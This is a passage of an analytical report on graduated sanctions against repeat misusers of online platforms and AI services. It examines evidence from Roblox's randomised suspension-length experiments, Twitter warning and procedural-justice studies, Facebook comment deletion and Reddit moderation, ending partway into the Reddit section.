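# Graduated Sanctions Against Repeat Misusers of AI Systems

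## What graduated sanctions are and how their effect is measured

Graduated sanctions are penalties that increase with the number or seriousness of a user's violations. Most large online services use some version of them. A first offence on a video site or a gaming network usually brings a warning, later offences bring temporary restrictions, and a user who keeps breaking the rules permanently loses the account. Companies that sell access to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have adopted much of this scheme against people who use the models to harass others, run scams or plan violence.

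Recorded violations can fall after a penalty even if nobody's conduct has changed. The penalised person may be behaving better, but they may also be temporarily locked out or continuing under another name. The penalty may also have fallen on someone who did nothing wrong. The figures that companies publish about their own systems tend not to distinguish between these possibilities.

### A typical ladder

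The mildest sanction is a warning, which has no consequence for the user beyond the removal of the offending content. Next is a strike, a recorded violation that counts towards a heavier penalty and usually expires. Strikes lead first to the loss of single features, such as posting or messaging, and then to suspension, a temporary loss of access to the account or to some of its features. A ban makes the loss of access permanent. In a few cases the company also reports the user to the police. Services often add smaller steps. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lists nine possible responses to a suspect post. These range from no action, through reduced visibility and a puzzle that is hard for bots to solve, to permanent removal of the author.

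YouTube has one of the best-known systems of graduated sanctions. A channel's first violation typically brings only a warning, which expires after 90 days if the user completes a short training session on the rule they broke. The next violation brings a strike, and the channel cannot post for a week. A second strike within the same 90 days blocks posting for two weeks, and a third may lead to the channel's permanent removal. Each strike expires 90 days after YouTube issues it, and deleting the video does not remove the strike.

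Xbox (2023), Microsoft's gaming network, gives more strikes for more serious violations, much as many countries put points on a driving licence. A player with two strikes loses messaging, party chat and multiplayer games for one day. The suspension lasts seven days at four strikes and a year at eight, the maximum. The player keeps purchased games and can still play alone. Strikes stay on the record for six months, so a player who serves the full year returns with none.

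A short expiry period keeps occasional slips from adding up, but it also helps offenders who space out their violations. On YouTube's published timetable, a channel that broke the rules once every hundred days would never have two active strikes at once. A low threshold for removal stops persistent offenders early, but it also removes more people whom the service has judged wrongly.

Most ladders also let the service skip rungs. YouTube may terminate a channel for a single case of severe abuse, and Xbox reserves the right to shut down an account, including its purchases, for illegal activity. AI companies use similar lower rungs. A warning from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is "a notice, not an immediate suspension", according to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, though continued violations can lead to deactivation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also warns users.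 For customers who connect their own software to its models, it bases warnings on thresholds of violations across the customer's entire account, according to *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* also describes "enhanced safety filters", a middle rung that tightens the screening of a user's requests but leaves the account open.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out a zero-tolerance policy for violence instead of graduated sanctions. The company aims to revoke access immediately, ban the user's other accounts and detect attempts to open new ones. It also notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Police notification depends on how dangerous the person seems, so it can happen to a user with no earlier violations.

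### Why start low and escalate

The best-known argument for starting with small penalties comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how farmers, fishers and forest users manage shared resources. In 1990 she set out eight "design principles" common to arrangements that had lasted for generations, and the fifth was graduated sanctions. In *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, she recalls that this finding puzzled her. The economics of crime held that a penalty must outweigh the expected gain from the offence, yet in many of these communities the first penalty was too small to affect that calculation. She came to see the first penalty mainly as a way to inform the offender. Offenders learn that others noticed the breach, which makes them more confident that other people would be caught too. They also learn that the group still trusts them and wants only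 a token in return. If the group ignored the breach, people who cooperate only if others do might stop.

The evidence for this principle is decent but not overwhelming. Ostrom reports a review in which 73 percent of the 33 studies moderately or strongly supported her design principles, but that figure covers all eight principles. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) examined the rules of 24 historical commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, each of which had lasted at least 180 years. They concluded that graduated sanctions mattered less than Ostrom's list suggests, and that commoners used them mainly against immediate threats to the resource. Commons that governed themselves used fewer sanctions of any kind.

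Online services also lack much of the context that accompanied the small first penalty in Ostrom's cases. The resource users she studied generally wrote their own rules and chose their own monitors. Her first principle was a clear boundary, so that everyone knew who belonged to the group. A service where anyone can open an account in a minute has no such boundary, and a reminder that misuse has been noticed means less to someone who can return under a new account.

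A more practical reason to start with mild penalties is that some users do not know the rules and services misjudge others. Wilson and colleagues note that even the best known classifier, a program that sorts content into benign and abusive, will make thousands to millions of mistakes when a large network runs it on everything. A false positive, a legitimate user or request treated as a violation, does less damage if it leads to a warning or a puzzle than if it leads to a ban. Mild penalties therefore let a service act on weaker evidence, and so act more often.

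Acting more often matters because criminologists have found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of the research, attributes the effect specifically to the certainty of apprehension. Lengthening an already long prison sentence adds little deterrence, possibly none. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) offers a partial explanation: criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Users of some online services don't know the penalties well either. Xbox introduced its strikes partly because players kept asking how its penalties escalated.

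Certainty is not enough by itself, though. Nagin describes a randomised trial in which the threat of a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines. He takes this to mean that the consequence need not be harsh but must impose some real loss on the offender. He also discusses California's "three strikes" law, under which penalties escalate to a sentence of 25 years or more for a third strike. Researchers compared people convicted of two qualifying offences with people who had stood trial for a second one but were convicted of something lesser. Arrest rates were about 20 percent lower in the group that faced the third strike, although the cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. So the threat of the next sanction can work, at least when that sanction is very severe. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, accepts that people respond to the perceived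 certainty of punishment but calls deterrence a costly way to obtain minor gains in compliance. All of this evidence concerns courts and prisons, and how far it applies to a sanction such as a week without uploads is uncertain.

### Deterrence, incapacitation and education

Suppose a forum suspends a user for seven days for insulting a classmate. The user posts no insults there during that week because they cannot use the service, an effect called incapacitation. After the suspension, the user may be tempted again but hold back for fear of a longer one, which is deterrence. Or the user may have thought the remarks were harmless teasing and learned from the notice that the rules forbid them. In that case the suspension educated the user, and a warning might have worked as well.

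The three effects should last for different lengths of time. Incapacitation ends when the suspension does. Deterrence should last as long as the user believes in the threat, and may weaken once the strikes expire. The effect of education doesn't depend on a threat. But a count of violations over the month after the penalty combines all three effects. Criminologists had the same problem when studying prisons, and Nagin faults the early studies of imprisonment and crime for confounding deterrence with incapacitation.

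Criminologists also distinguish general deterrence, the effect of the threat on everybody, from specific deterrence, the effect of the punishment on the person who receives it. Punishment can fail to deter the person who receives it, or even make them more likely to reoffend. Nagin and his co-authors concluded that imprisonment has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it, compared with penalties outside prison. Figures on repeat offences don't measure general deterrence, because they don't count the people whom the threat deterred from offending at all.

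### Why a raw reoffence rate misleads

Companies usually defend graduated sanctions with a reoffence rate, the share of penalised users who are caught in a further violation within a stated period. YouTube argued in *Making our strikes system clear* (2019) that its system works, citing the 94 percent of users with a first strike who never get a second. Xbox reported that only a third of the players it suspended in 2022 received a second suspension, and inferred that players quickly learn what is acceptable. Neither figure comes with a comparison group, and many of those users might have stopped without a penalty, particularly if their first violation was an accident or an isolated lapse.

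An invented example shows how inaccurate such a rate can be. A service suspends 1,000 users. Of these, 300 leave for good, 200 open new accounts and keep breaking the rules, and 500 return to their old accounts, where 200 of them offend again. The service detects half of those 200 and does not recognise the people behind the new accounts. It therefore reports a reoffence rate of 10 percent, counting the 300 who left as reformed. In fact, 400 of the 1,000 have reoffended, which is 57 percent of the 700 who still use the service.

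The rate also depends on how many violations the company detects. If the company cuts its moderation staff, it will catch fewer second violations, and the ladder will appear to work better. Penalised users may also have learned only to hide their violations, and readers cannot tell from the published rate how many did so and how many stopped.

Comparisons between rungs are also misleading because people with many strikes differ from people with few. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports two field experiments on the gaming platform Roblox. During the experiment, 27 percent of users suspended for an hour after a first violation within a month reoffended, compared with 47 percent of those suspended for a day after a second violation. The more likely explanation for the higher rate is that the second group contained more habitual offenders to begin with, not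 that the longer suspension made people behave worse.

A randomised comparison removes this problem. The service randomly assigns one of two penalties to each user who has committed the same kind of violation, as the Roblox team did. With enough users, the two groups will be alike in temperament, history and luck, so a later difference between them must come from the penalty. Missed violations distort the results for both groups about equally, provided the penalty does not change how well users hide their violations.

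That condition matters because a heavier penalty may lead more people to quit or switch accounts. Careful researchers therefore treat linked accounts as one person and measure how active people remain as well as how often they offend. A trial that compares short and long suspensions cannot show what would have happened without a suspension.

### How misuse of a language model differs from a bad post

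Nearly all of this experience comes from services where people post things for others to see. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025), written by two members of the board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, observes that social media moderation deals mainly with what users may post, while disputes about language models centre on what the platform tells the user. An AI company has to judge both the instruction and the response, as the University of Chicago's *Content warning label* notes in describing a study of 14 AI tools. The model can refuse a request before the company imposes any penalty, so some of the violations on a user's record will be failed attempts.

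Other users can see an abusive post and report it, and every penalty in the Roblox experiments began with such a report. A conversation with a chatbot has no third party to complain, so the chance of being caught depends on the company's own monitoring. At OpenAI, automated systems flag activity and trained staff then assess it in context, including patterns over time, because a message that looks harmless alone can be part of a worrying series. The research on certainty supports closer monitoring, but monitoring chatbot conversations raises an unusual privacy problem. People ask chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) describes the result as a potentially more intimate record than search engines or social networks hold.

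Losing access to a chatbot also takes less from a user than losing access to a video or gaming platform. A banned YouTube channel loses its subscribers, and a suspended Xbox player is cut off from friends there. Someone who misuses a chatbot in private has no audience to lose and can often get the same service from a new account or a competitor. Anthropic lets banned users export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation.

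Timing is probably the most serious difference. Removing a post limits how many people see it, but closing an account does not retract an answer the user has already read. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI gave chat logs to the police after an attack, when a ban could prevent only further requests. For the most dangerous uses, escalating sanctions only after a second or third violation may be too late.

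Some users are automated agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Johnson (2026) notes in *Deliberative Curation* that many of these agents keep no memory from one interaction to the next. A penalty cannot deter an agent that has no record of it, so Johnson argues that sanctions must work as enforced limits on access. He proposes such a graduated scheme but did not test it in his simulation. The person who runs the agents can still learn from a ban, even if they learn only to avoid another one.

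A service can limit a person's access only if it can recognise that person. Ban evasion is when a banned person returns through another account. YouTube forbids this and may close every channel the person owns. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a comparison of AI providers' terms, found that these often prohibit circumventing bans too. Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that look independent but belong to one operator, who can use them before any ban. If a service bans an account at its third strike, an operator with 100 Sybil accounts can collect 200 strikes without losing any of them.

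## Longer and shorter suspensions on Roblox

Roblox is one of the few services to have published a randomised comparison of two penalties. Its users build games, play games built by others, and talk by text and voice. About 79.5 million people used it each day in mid-2024. That summer Gleason and colleagues, all Roblox employees at the time, ran two experiments on the length of its suspensions, with about 774,000 users in total.

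### How the experiments worked

The first experiment covered 511,304 users who had just committed their first violation in a month. Roblox randomly assigned half of them to a one-hour suspension and half to a one-day suspension. The second covered 262,745 users with a second violation in a month and compared one-day suspensions with three-day ones. The researchers chose an hour as the shortest penalty because, like a time-out, it interrupts play but lets the player return later the same day. According to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*, the violations were harassment, bullying and scamming, which includes asking for personal information. Roblox left out its most serious violations and all users under 13.

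Most users whose violation was their first in a month had broken the rules before. In the first experiment, only 28 percent had a clean record, and about 41 percent had five or more earlier violations. In the second experiment, about 72 percent had five or more.

Both experiments ran for 26 days, from 19 July to 14 August 2024. The researchers followed each user from the start of the suspension to the end of the experiment, so they had almost four weeks of data on users suspended on the first day but only a few hours on those suspended on the last. This makes the overall reoffence rates look lower than they would over a fixed period. Among users whom the researchers could follow for 21 days, the rate rises from 27 to 39 percent for hour-long suspensions, and from 47 to 63 percent for one-day suspensions after a second violation.

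The researchers started counting when a suspension began rather than when it ended. Roblox players often have several accounts, so someone suspended on one could still play on another. Counting from when the account reopened would have missed whatever the player did elsewhere during the suspension.

Roblox's detection systems cluster accounts that seem to belong to one person. The researchers treated each cluster as one user, both when they assigned the penalty and when they counted later violations. Otherwise, one person could have received an hour's suspension on one account and a day's suspension on another.

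### Small but clear reductions

Longer suspensions led to fewer reoffenders in both experiments. After a first violation, 25.2 percent of users suspended for a day reoffended, compared with 27.0 percent of those suspended for an hour. The difference is about 1.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 2.1), or 6.7 percent in relative terms. After a second violation, 43.4 percent of users suspended for three days reoffended, compared with 47.2 percent of those suspended for one day. That difference is 3.8 points (95 percent confidence interval 3.5 to 4.2), or 8.1 percent in relative terms. With samples this large, chance is very unlikely to explain either result.

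| Share of users who reoffended | First violation: 1 hour | First violation: 1 day | Fall in points | Second violation: 1 day | Second violation: 3 days | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole experiment | 27.0% | 25.2% | 1.8 | 47.2% | 43.4% | 3.8 |
| By day 7 | 20.5% | 18.6% | 1.9 | 38.2% | 33.5% | 4.7 |
| By day 14 | 30.8% | 29.0% | 1.8 | 53.9% | 50.1% | 3.8 |
| By day 21 | 38.6% | 37.4% | 1.2 | 63.0% | 60.1% | 2.9 |
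| No earlier violations | 12.8% | 11.2% | 1.6 | – | – | – |
| 1–4 earlier violations | 20.9% | 19.0% | 1.9 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 4.4 |
| 5 or more earlier violations | 41.5% | 39.7% | 1.8 | 53.2% | 49.6% | 3.6 |

Roblox would need to suspend about 55 users for a day instead of an hour after a first violation to prevent one of them from reoffending. After a second violation, it would need to suspend about 26 users for three days instead of one. Both come to roughly 53 extra days of suspension for each reoffender avoided. Whether the longer suspensions are worthwhile depends on how much harm a typical reoffence does, which the experiments did not measure.

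The other measures of bad behaviour were less consistent. The number of penalties per user fell by 6.4 percent in the first experiment but only 3.4 percent in the second. Reports by other players fell by 4.6 percent in the first and did not fall measurably in the second. The share of people who reoffended in the second experiment fell by 8.1 percent, much more than the number of penalties, so I think three-day suspensions did little to restrain the most prolific offenders.

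Users who reoffended after a longer suspension also took longer to do so, by about 11 hours in the first experiment and 12 in the second. Gleason and colleagues count this delay among the benefits. But the longer suspension kept users out of their original accounts for an extra 23 hours in the first experiment and 48 in the second, so the delay may not reflect any restraint.

### Fading after the first week

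The relative gap between the groups was widest while only the longer suspension was still in force. It narrowed quickly over the next few days. By day 21 the relative fall was 3.1 percent in the first experiment and 4.6 percent in the second. Gleason and colleagues conclude that the effect of a longer suspension wanes but persists for at least three weeks.

The persistence of the gap is weaker than it sounds because these reoffense rates are cumulative, so someone who reoffended on day 2 still counts on day 21. A gap that opened in the first few days would still be visible three weeks later even if the two groups behaved identically after that.

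By a rough calculation from the published rates, users who got through the first week without a violation were about as likely to reoffend in the next two weeks whether their suspension was the longer or the shorter one. In the first experiment, 79.5 percent of the one-hour group had not reoffended by day 7. Over the next two weeks, 18.1 percent of the whole group reoffended for the first time, which is 23 percent of those who had not reoffended by day 7. The same calculation gives 23 percent for the one-day group, and 40 percent for both groups in the second experiment.

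This check has two weaknesses. The day-21 rates cover only users suspended in about the first five days of the experiment, while the day-7 rates cover many more. The longer suspension may also have left more habitual offenders among users who had not reoffended after a week, which could hide a small lasting deterrent effect. Still, nearly all of the benefit seems to have come in the first week. Gleason and colleagues describe the early effect as deterrence that wears off, but incapacitation would produce much the same pattern.

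### Playing on through other accounts

After the shorter suspension had ended and while the longer one was still in force, the longer one reduced reoffences by 33 percent in the first experiment and 26 percent in the second. The reduction would have been 100 percent if the suspension had kept users off the platform. The researchers infer that users probably switched to alternate accounts. A few of the violations may have happened before the suspension and been reviewed by moderators only after it began, but this is unlikely to explain most of them.

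The activity data also suggest that suspended users switched to other accounts. A three-day suspension closes an account for two days longer than a one-day suspension, yet users who received it were active on only 0.2 fewer days on average. Total time on the platform did not change measurably in either experiment.

Some users must have had many accounts. A single account can be online for at most 624 hours in 26 days. In the second experiment, users with five or more earlier violations averaged more than 430 hours, although the researchers followed many of them for much less than the full period. Across the whole one-day group, the standard deviation was about 8,000 hours, which would be impossible if each user had one account. Either some people ran many accounts at once, or Roblox's systems merged the accounts of different people, such as siblings who share a computer.

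Gleason and colleagues present the small effect on engagement as good news for platforms, which may fear that strict penalties drive users away. It is equally plausible that the effect was small because users could easily get around the suspensions. The researchers acknowledge that longer suspensions could reduce engagement more on platforms where users are less able to open alternate accounts.

Unlinked accounts are a more serious problem because they could distort the main result. Roblox says in *Introducing the Ban API and Alt Account Detection*, a post for game developers, that it tuned its account linking to minimise false positives and may miss some alternate accounts. The researchers could not attribute offences on those accounts to the suspended user. A longer suspension gives people more reason to switch accounts, so it may also have hidden more offences. If, of every 100 users,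 two more in the one-day group than in the one-hour group reoffended only on unlinked accounts, that would be enough to cancel the entire effect in the first experiment.

According to the same post, automatically blocking suspected alternate accounts, initially for bans from individual games, is a first step towards suspending alternate accounts on the platform. With better blocking, a longer suspension would presumably prevent more violations while it lasted. We can't tell from these experiments whether people would behave better afterwards.

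### First-time and frequent violators

The researchers also grouped users by the number of violations in their whole history on Roblox. In the first experiment, suspending users for a day instead of an hour reduced reoffending by 12.6 percent among those with no earlier violations, 9.0 percent among those with one to four, and 4.4 percent among those with five or more. Gleason and colleagues conclude that longer suspensions are most effective for first-time violators.

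In percentage points, however, the fall was similar in all three groups, at 1.6 points for first-time violators, 1.9 for the middle group and 1.8 for frequent violators. The relative effect is larger for first-time violators mainly because their baseline rate of reoffending is so low. In the second experiment, the less frequent violators did respond somewhat more in both relative and percentage-point terms, with a fall of 4.4 points against 3.6 for the more frequent violators.

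The relative figures show how much a longer suspension changes a newcomer's risk. A service that wants to prevent as many people as possible from reoffending should look at the percentage-point differences instead, and those from the first experiment give no reason to reserve longer suspensions for newcomers. If anything, longer suspensions burdened newcomers more. First-time violators suspended for a day instead of an hour spent 5.1 percent less time on Roblox during the experiment, about an hour and a half, while frequent violators lost no measurable time. Even with a suspension of only an hour, 87 percent of first-time violators did not reoffend during the experiment.

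Frequent violators are the harder problem for any system of graduated sanctions. Even after a three-day suspension, half of them reoffended before the experiment ended. Gleason and colleagues suggest that such users may need stronger measures after a certain point, though they note that researchers disagree on whether escalating penalties are effective or even defensible. Their experiments varied the length of one suspension at a time, so they did not test whether escalation, such as an hour followed by a day, works better than a day on both occasions.

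Purdue University describes research on temporary bans on a knowledge-sharing platform, which also found that users reacted most strongly to their first ban. They came back posting more, and the quality of their posts fell. The effect had largely faded by the third ban. Users whom the platform had recognised with badges or highlighted answers instead posted less, and their posts improved. Newcomers may respond most to a penalty, but not always as the operator hopes.

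### What a comparison of two suspensions can't show

Every user in both experiments received a suspension, so the results measure only the effect of an extra 23 hours or an extra two days. The one-hour suspension was also a weaker penalty than it looks, because Roblox starts a suspension when a moderator acts on the report, whether or not the user is online. Some users were probably asleep or at school during theirs, though they still had to acknowledge a notice before they could play again. For them, the first experiment effectively compared a warning with a day's suspension. If so, a full day without the account achieved only slightly more than the notice did.

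Research on drivers shows the value of comparing punished people with unpunished people. Under a German rule, drivers who commit a series of speeding offences within 365 days should lose their licence for a month. *Speeding, Punishment, and Recidivism* (Gehrsitz, 2017) compared drivers whose offences fell just inside that period with drivers whose offences fell just outside it. Suspension lowered the probability of reoffending within a year by 20 percent. A month is only a twelfth of a year, so lost driving time alone would not easily account for the reduction. However, a month without a car is a much heavier loss than a day without a game, and drivers can't get a second licence the way players can open a second account with a new email address.

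The results may hold best for visible misconduct, because Roblox penalised only users whom others had reported. Players who insult strangers in a crowded game are more likely to be reported than players who deceive one person in private. The results also don't extend to the most serious violations, which Roblox excluded, or to suspensions longer than three days. A service can therefore learn very little from them about how someone who wants help planning violence would react to a suspension.

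Gleason and colleagues did test one threat to the comparison. Users talk about their penalties, and a day's suspension might seem unfair, or deter less, if a friend got an hour for the same offense. The researchers checked whether users suspended for a day reoffended more when more of their friends had received the shorter penalty, and found no strong evidence that they did.

### Studies without random assignment

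Before the Roblox experiments, the main evidence on suspension length came from Pigg Party, a Japanese chat platform where people meet as avatars. In *Effects of suspensions on offences and damage of suspended offenders*, Yokotani and Takano (2022) analysed six months of data covering 263,491 users, 182,227 offences and 12,780 suspensions. They compared outcomes after suspensions with outcomes in a simulated version of the network. The risk of offending was lower after 24-hour, 48-hour and permanent suspensions. Gleason and colleagues point out that Yokotani and Takano did not identify any key difference between the 24-hour and 48-hour suspensions.

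The Pigg Party study has an advantage over the Roblox experiments because it also measured effects on the people around the offender. Their risk of offending fell too, and permanent suspensions were particularly effective for popular offenders and their peers. But the Pigg Party suspensions were not assigned at random, so the estimates depend on how well the simulation represents what would have happened without them. A permanent suspension also lowers offending on the suspended account by definition, even if the person offends elsewhere.

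The results from Wikipedia are less encouraging. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, followed 6,026 editors after their first temporary block for offences such as personal attacks or edit warring. Within six months, 38.5 percent had received another block. Editors blocked for more than a day were no less likely to reoffend than those blocked for a day or less, but 30 percent of them quit within a month, compared with 24 percent after shorter blocks.

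This does not necessarily contradict the Roblox findings. Wikipedia's moderators chose the length of each block, and they may have given longer ones to editors who were more likely to offend again, which would hide any benefit. The sample was also much smaller, at about 6,000 editors, so a difference of 1.8 points like the one in the first Roblox experiment would probably not have been statistically significant. The editors who received long blocks may also have been less attached to the site already, which could explain their higher departure rate.

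*I'll be back* (2021) compared the posts of suspended Twitter accounts before suspension and after reinstatement. Measures of disgust and of overall positive or negative tone were similar in both periods, giving no sign that suspension had made these users more agreeable. Tone is a crude proxy for rule-breaking, however, since there are polite scams and angry posts that break no rules.

### Roblox's later penalties

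The experiments have informed Roblox's suspension policy, according to Northeastern University. The company has since put more emphasis on penalties that affect only chat. In the February 2026 edition of its *Safety Snapshot*, it announced chat time-outs ranging from five minutes to several days, depending on the number and severity of the violations. Previously, repeated minor chat violations led to a time-out of at most 30 minutes. Users can still play games and sell their creations during a time-out, but they can lose their whole account for repeated violations.

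Roblox has also experimented with notices that tell users in real time when they have broken a chat rule. Its *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) reports that the notices and time-outs together reduced filtered messages by 5 percent and penalties from abuse reports by 6 percent. The 6 percent fall is not directly comparable to the 6.4 percent fall in penalties from replacing one-hour suspensions with one-day suspensions, because the suspension experiments included only people who had already received a penalty, and Roblox does not separate the effect of the notices from that of the time-outs.

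## Warnings and fair treatment on Twitter, Facebook and Reddit

Roblox combined its rule notices with time-outs, but on other platforms researchers have studied messages that impose no penalty themselves. These messages warn of a penalty, explain the rules, or tell people that a moderator has removed their comment. They can reduce violations, though the reductions are often small and at least one disappeared within a month.

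### A warning from a stranger on Twitter

In the summer of 2020, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested whether the prospect of suspension would lead Twitter users to post hateful language less often (*Short of Suspension*, 2021). They worked outside the company, so they had to find people who would believe such a warning. They collected 600,000 tweets containing words from a dictionary of hateful terms and picked out 5,754 users whose accounts were less than seven months old, because they expected Twitter to suspend newer accounts more often. They saved lists of these users' followers, and within two weeks Twitter had suspended 59 of the users. The researchers then looked for followers who had used a hateful term in at least 3 percent of their tweets over the past month. After further filtering, they had 4,327 followers of 27 suspended accounts.

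They randomly assigned these followers to receive one of six warnings or to a control group of about 700 people who received none. Each warning was a public tweet from an account the researchers had set up, which had around 100 followers. According to Popular Science's *Polite warnings are surprisingly good at reducing hate speech on social media*, the tweet told the user that an account they followed had been suspended for similar language and that they could be next. The six versions formed three pairs. One pair varied how serious the consequences of a suspension sounded, another how credible the threat was, and the third how legitimate the sender seemed. In the low-legitimacy version, the sender admitted not knowing much about Twitter.

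Over the next week, the warnings reduced the share of tweets with hateful language by 0.7 percentage points from an average of about 7 percent, a fall of a tenth. The average user posted about eight tweets a day, so the warnings prevented roughly one hateful tweet that week for every two or three people warned. After a month, the researchers found no effect.

Yildirim and colleagues consider the estimate conservative, because a warning from Twitter might have more effect than one from an unknown account. It might also cause more resentment. The researchers saw no sign of a backlash in the data, although some of the 200 or so replies were angry. The experiment has two limitations. The researchers counted words from a dictionary, not violations, and a person can be abusive without using any of them. Also, 1,889 of the users followed the same suspended account, so the result depends heavily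 on that account's followers.

The researchers based their messages on deterrence theory, but the results don't fit it especially well. Warnings that stressed the consequences of suspension had the smallest effects, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Users with more followers or more active accounts had more to lose, yet they did not respond detectably more. The high-legitimacy message produced the largest fall, perhaps 15 to 20 percent, but the differences between versions were too small to support any of the researchers' predictions about them. The researchers suggest that the warnings may simply have made people think about their language. This is consistent with Twitter's own trial of prompts, which asked people to reconsider a potentially offensive reply before posting it. The prompts threatened no penalty, but 34 percent of people reviewed the reply or didn't send it.

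### Procedural justice on Facebook

Procedural justice is how fair people think a decision process is, whatever its outcome. Research on police and courts suggests that people want four things from a process: a chance to give their side, consistent and open rules, respectful treatment, and an authority with trustworthy motives. According to the theory, people who are treated this way see the authority as legitimate and then follow its rules voluntarily. A service whose users did so would depend less on catching rule-breakers.

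Tyler, Katsaros and other researchers tested the theory in two studies on Facebook. Both appear in *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide from Yale's Social Media Governance Initiative (SMGI), which Katsaros directs. In the first study, the researchers surveyed people whose posts Facebook had removed and compared their answers with their earlier and later conduct. Those who thought the process fairer were less likely to break the rules again, after allowing for earlier violations. The second study was a randomised experiment in which some users received a lesson on Facebook's rules in the week after a removal. They later broke the rules less often and submitted fewer appeals than users who received no lesson. SMGI calls the improvement in rule-following "small but significant".

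The experiment is much better evidence of cause than the survey, but it doesn't show that fairness caused the improvement. The lesson taught people the rules and may also have made enforcement look more open and reasonable, and either effect could explain the result. Some people may have stopped appealing because they accepted the removal as fair, and others because they realised they would lose. Meta also uses education in its strike system, letting some users erase a strike by taking a short course.

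### A survey of 10,487 rule violators on Twitter

Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, surveyed users who had broken Twitter's rules on hateful conduct, abuse or the promotion of self-harm within the previous 30 days. Of those who saw the invitation, 5.6 percent, or 10,487 people, started the survey. Twitter supplied records of their violations for the six months before the survey and the 90 days after it. In those 90 days, 22 percent broke a rule again.

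People who thought Twitter had treated them fairly were less likely to reoffend, but the association was very small, with a standardised coefficient (beta) of −.05 after allowing for earlier violations. A user who rated the process about one point higher than another on a five-point scale was about two percentage points less likely to reoffend, at 20 percent instead of 22. The researchers' diagram gives a beta of −.07, which would make the difference about three points. Past violations were a better predictor, with a beta of .13, and the whole model explained only 3 percent of the variation in reoffending.

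Even this small association may not be causal. People who already accept Twitter's rules probably find enforcement fairer and also break fewer rules. The survey hints at this, since users who cared more about safety reoffended less and those who cared more about free speech reoffended more. Anyone who quit Twitter in disgust or moved to an unrecognised account would also have counted as reformed. Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish cause, but they write that procedural justice "is effective in online platform environments", which is a stronger claim than their data support. Twitter paid for much of the study, and two of the authors were its part-time advisers at the time.

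The answers about motive may be more useful to a company designing penalties. About a third of the respondents said they had thought the tweet was appropriate, 18.5 percent said they were defending themselves or someone else, and a tenth said they had lost their temper. Only 1.6 percent said they had wanted to hurt someone. People seldom admit to malice, so the true figure is probably higher. Still, a quarter of the respondents either believed Twitter had no rules about behaviour or weren't sure whether it did, even though Twitter had just enforced one against them.

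### Deleting and hiding comments on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) compared two ways Facebook dealt with threats and incitement to violence. A classifier scored each comment. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment except from users who had changed their settings to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the commenter. Commenters with a recent violation also could not post for 24 hours.

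A comment that scores just above a threshold is very similar to one that scores just below it, so the researchers could compare the people who wrote them almost as if Facebook had assigned these penalties at random. This method is called regression discontinuity. The data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million American adults from June to August 2022. The researchers left the 24-hour suspension out of the follow-up period, so lost posting time could not directly explain any improvement.

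Deleting a first offender's comment roughly halved the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted in the following week. The number was about 0.12 lower per user than the average of 0.23 among users just below the deletion threshold. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on the user's later violations, even in a sample of more than 700,000 users.

| Days after deletion | Fall in violations per first offender | Fall in violations per repeat offender | Fall in comments per first offender |
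|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 4.6 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 5.7 |
| 21 | 0.20 | 0.17 (not significant) | 4.0 (not significant) |
| 28 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 2.0 (not significant) |

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe the effect on violations as long-lasting because it was still visible after 28 days, when commenting had largely recovered. But these counts are cumulative, as the Roblox rates were. Among first offenders, violations had already fallen by 0.12 by day 7. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 28-day fall is 0.09 to 0.29, so all of the improvement could have come in the first week. Users also commented about a third less during that week, which gave them fewer chances to offend. Some may also have learned to word threats so that the classifier missed them.

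The most plausible reason deletion changed authors' behaviour and hiding did not is that Facebook warned people only when it deleted a comment. An author who doesn't know about a penalty can't respond to it. But Facebook hid milder comments than it deleted, and hiding might have had more effect on worse ones. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. There too, making offensive content less visible did not change how people behaved.

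Deleting a comment also prevented about 0.9 later violations in threads with 20 or fewer comments, compared with an average of 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. The reduction was almost as large when the researchers excluded the deleted comment's author. Other users saw no sign of the deletion, so seeing someone punished can't have deterred them. They probably behaved better because there was no threat to reply to.

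### Removals and explanations on Reddit

Volunteer moderators do much of this work on Reddit. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) examines ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Its moderators usually explain a removal in a public reply and tell the author how to appeal. Each removal works as a strike, since a third within six months brings a temporary ban.

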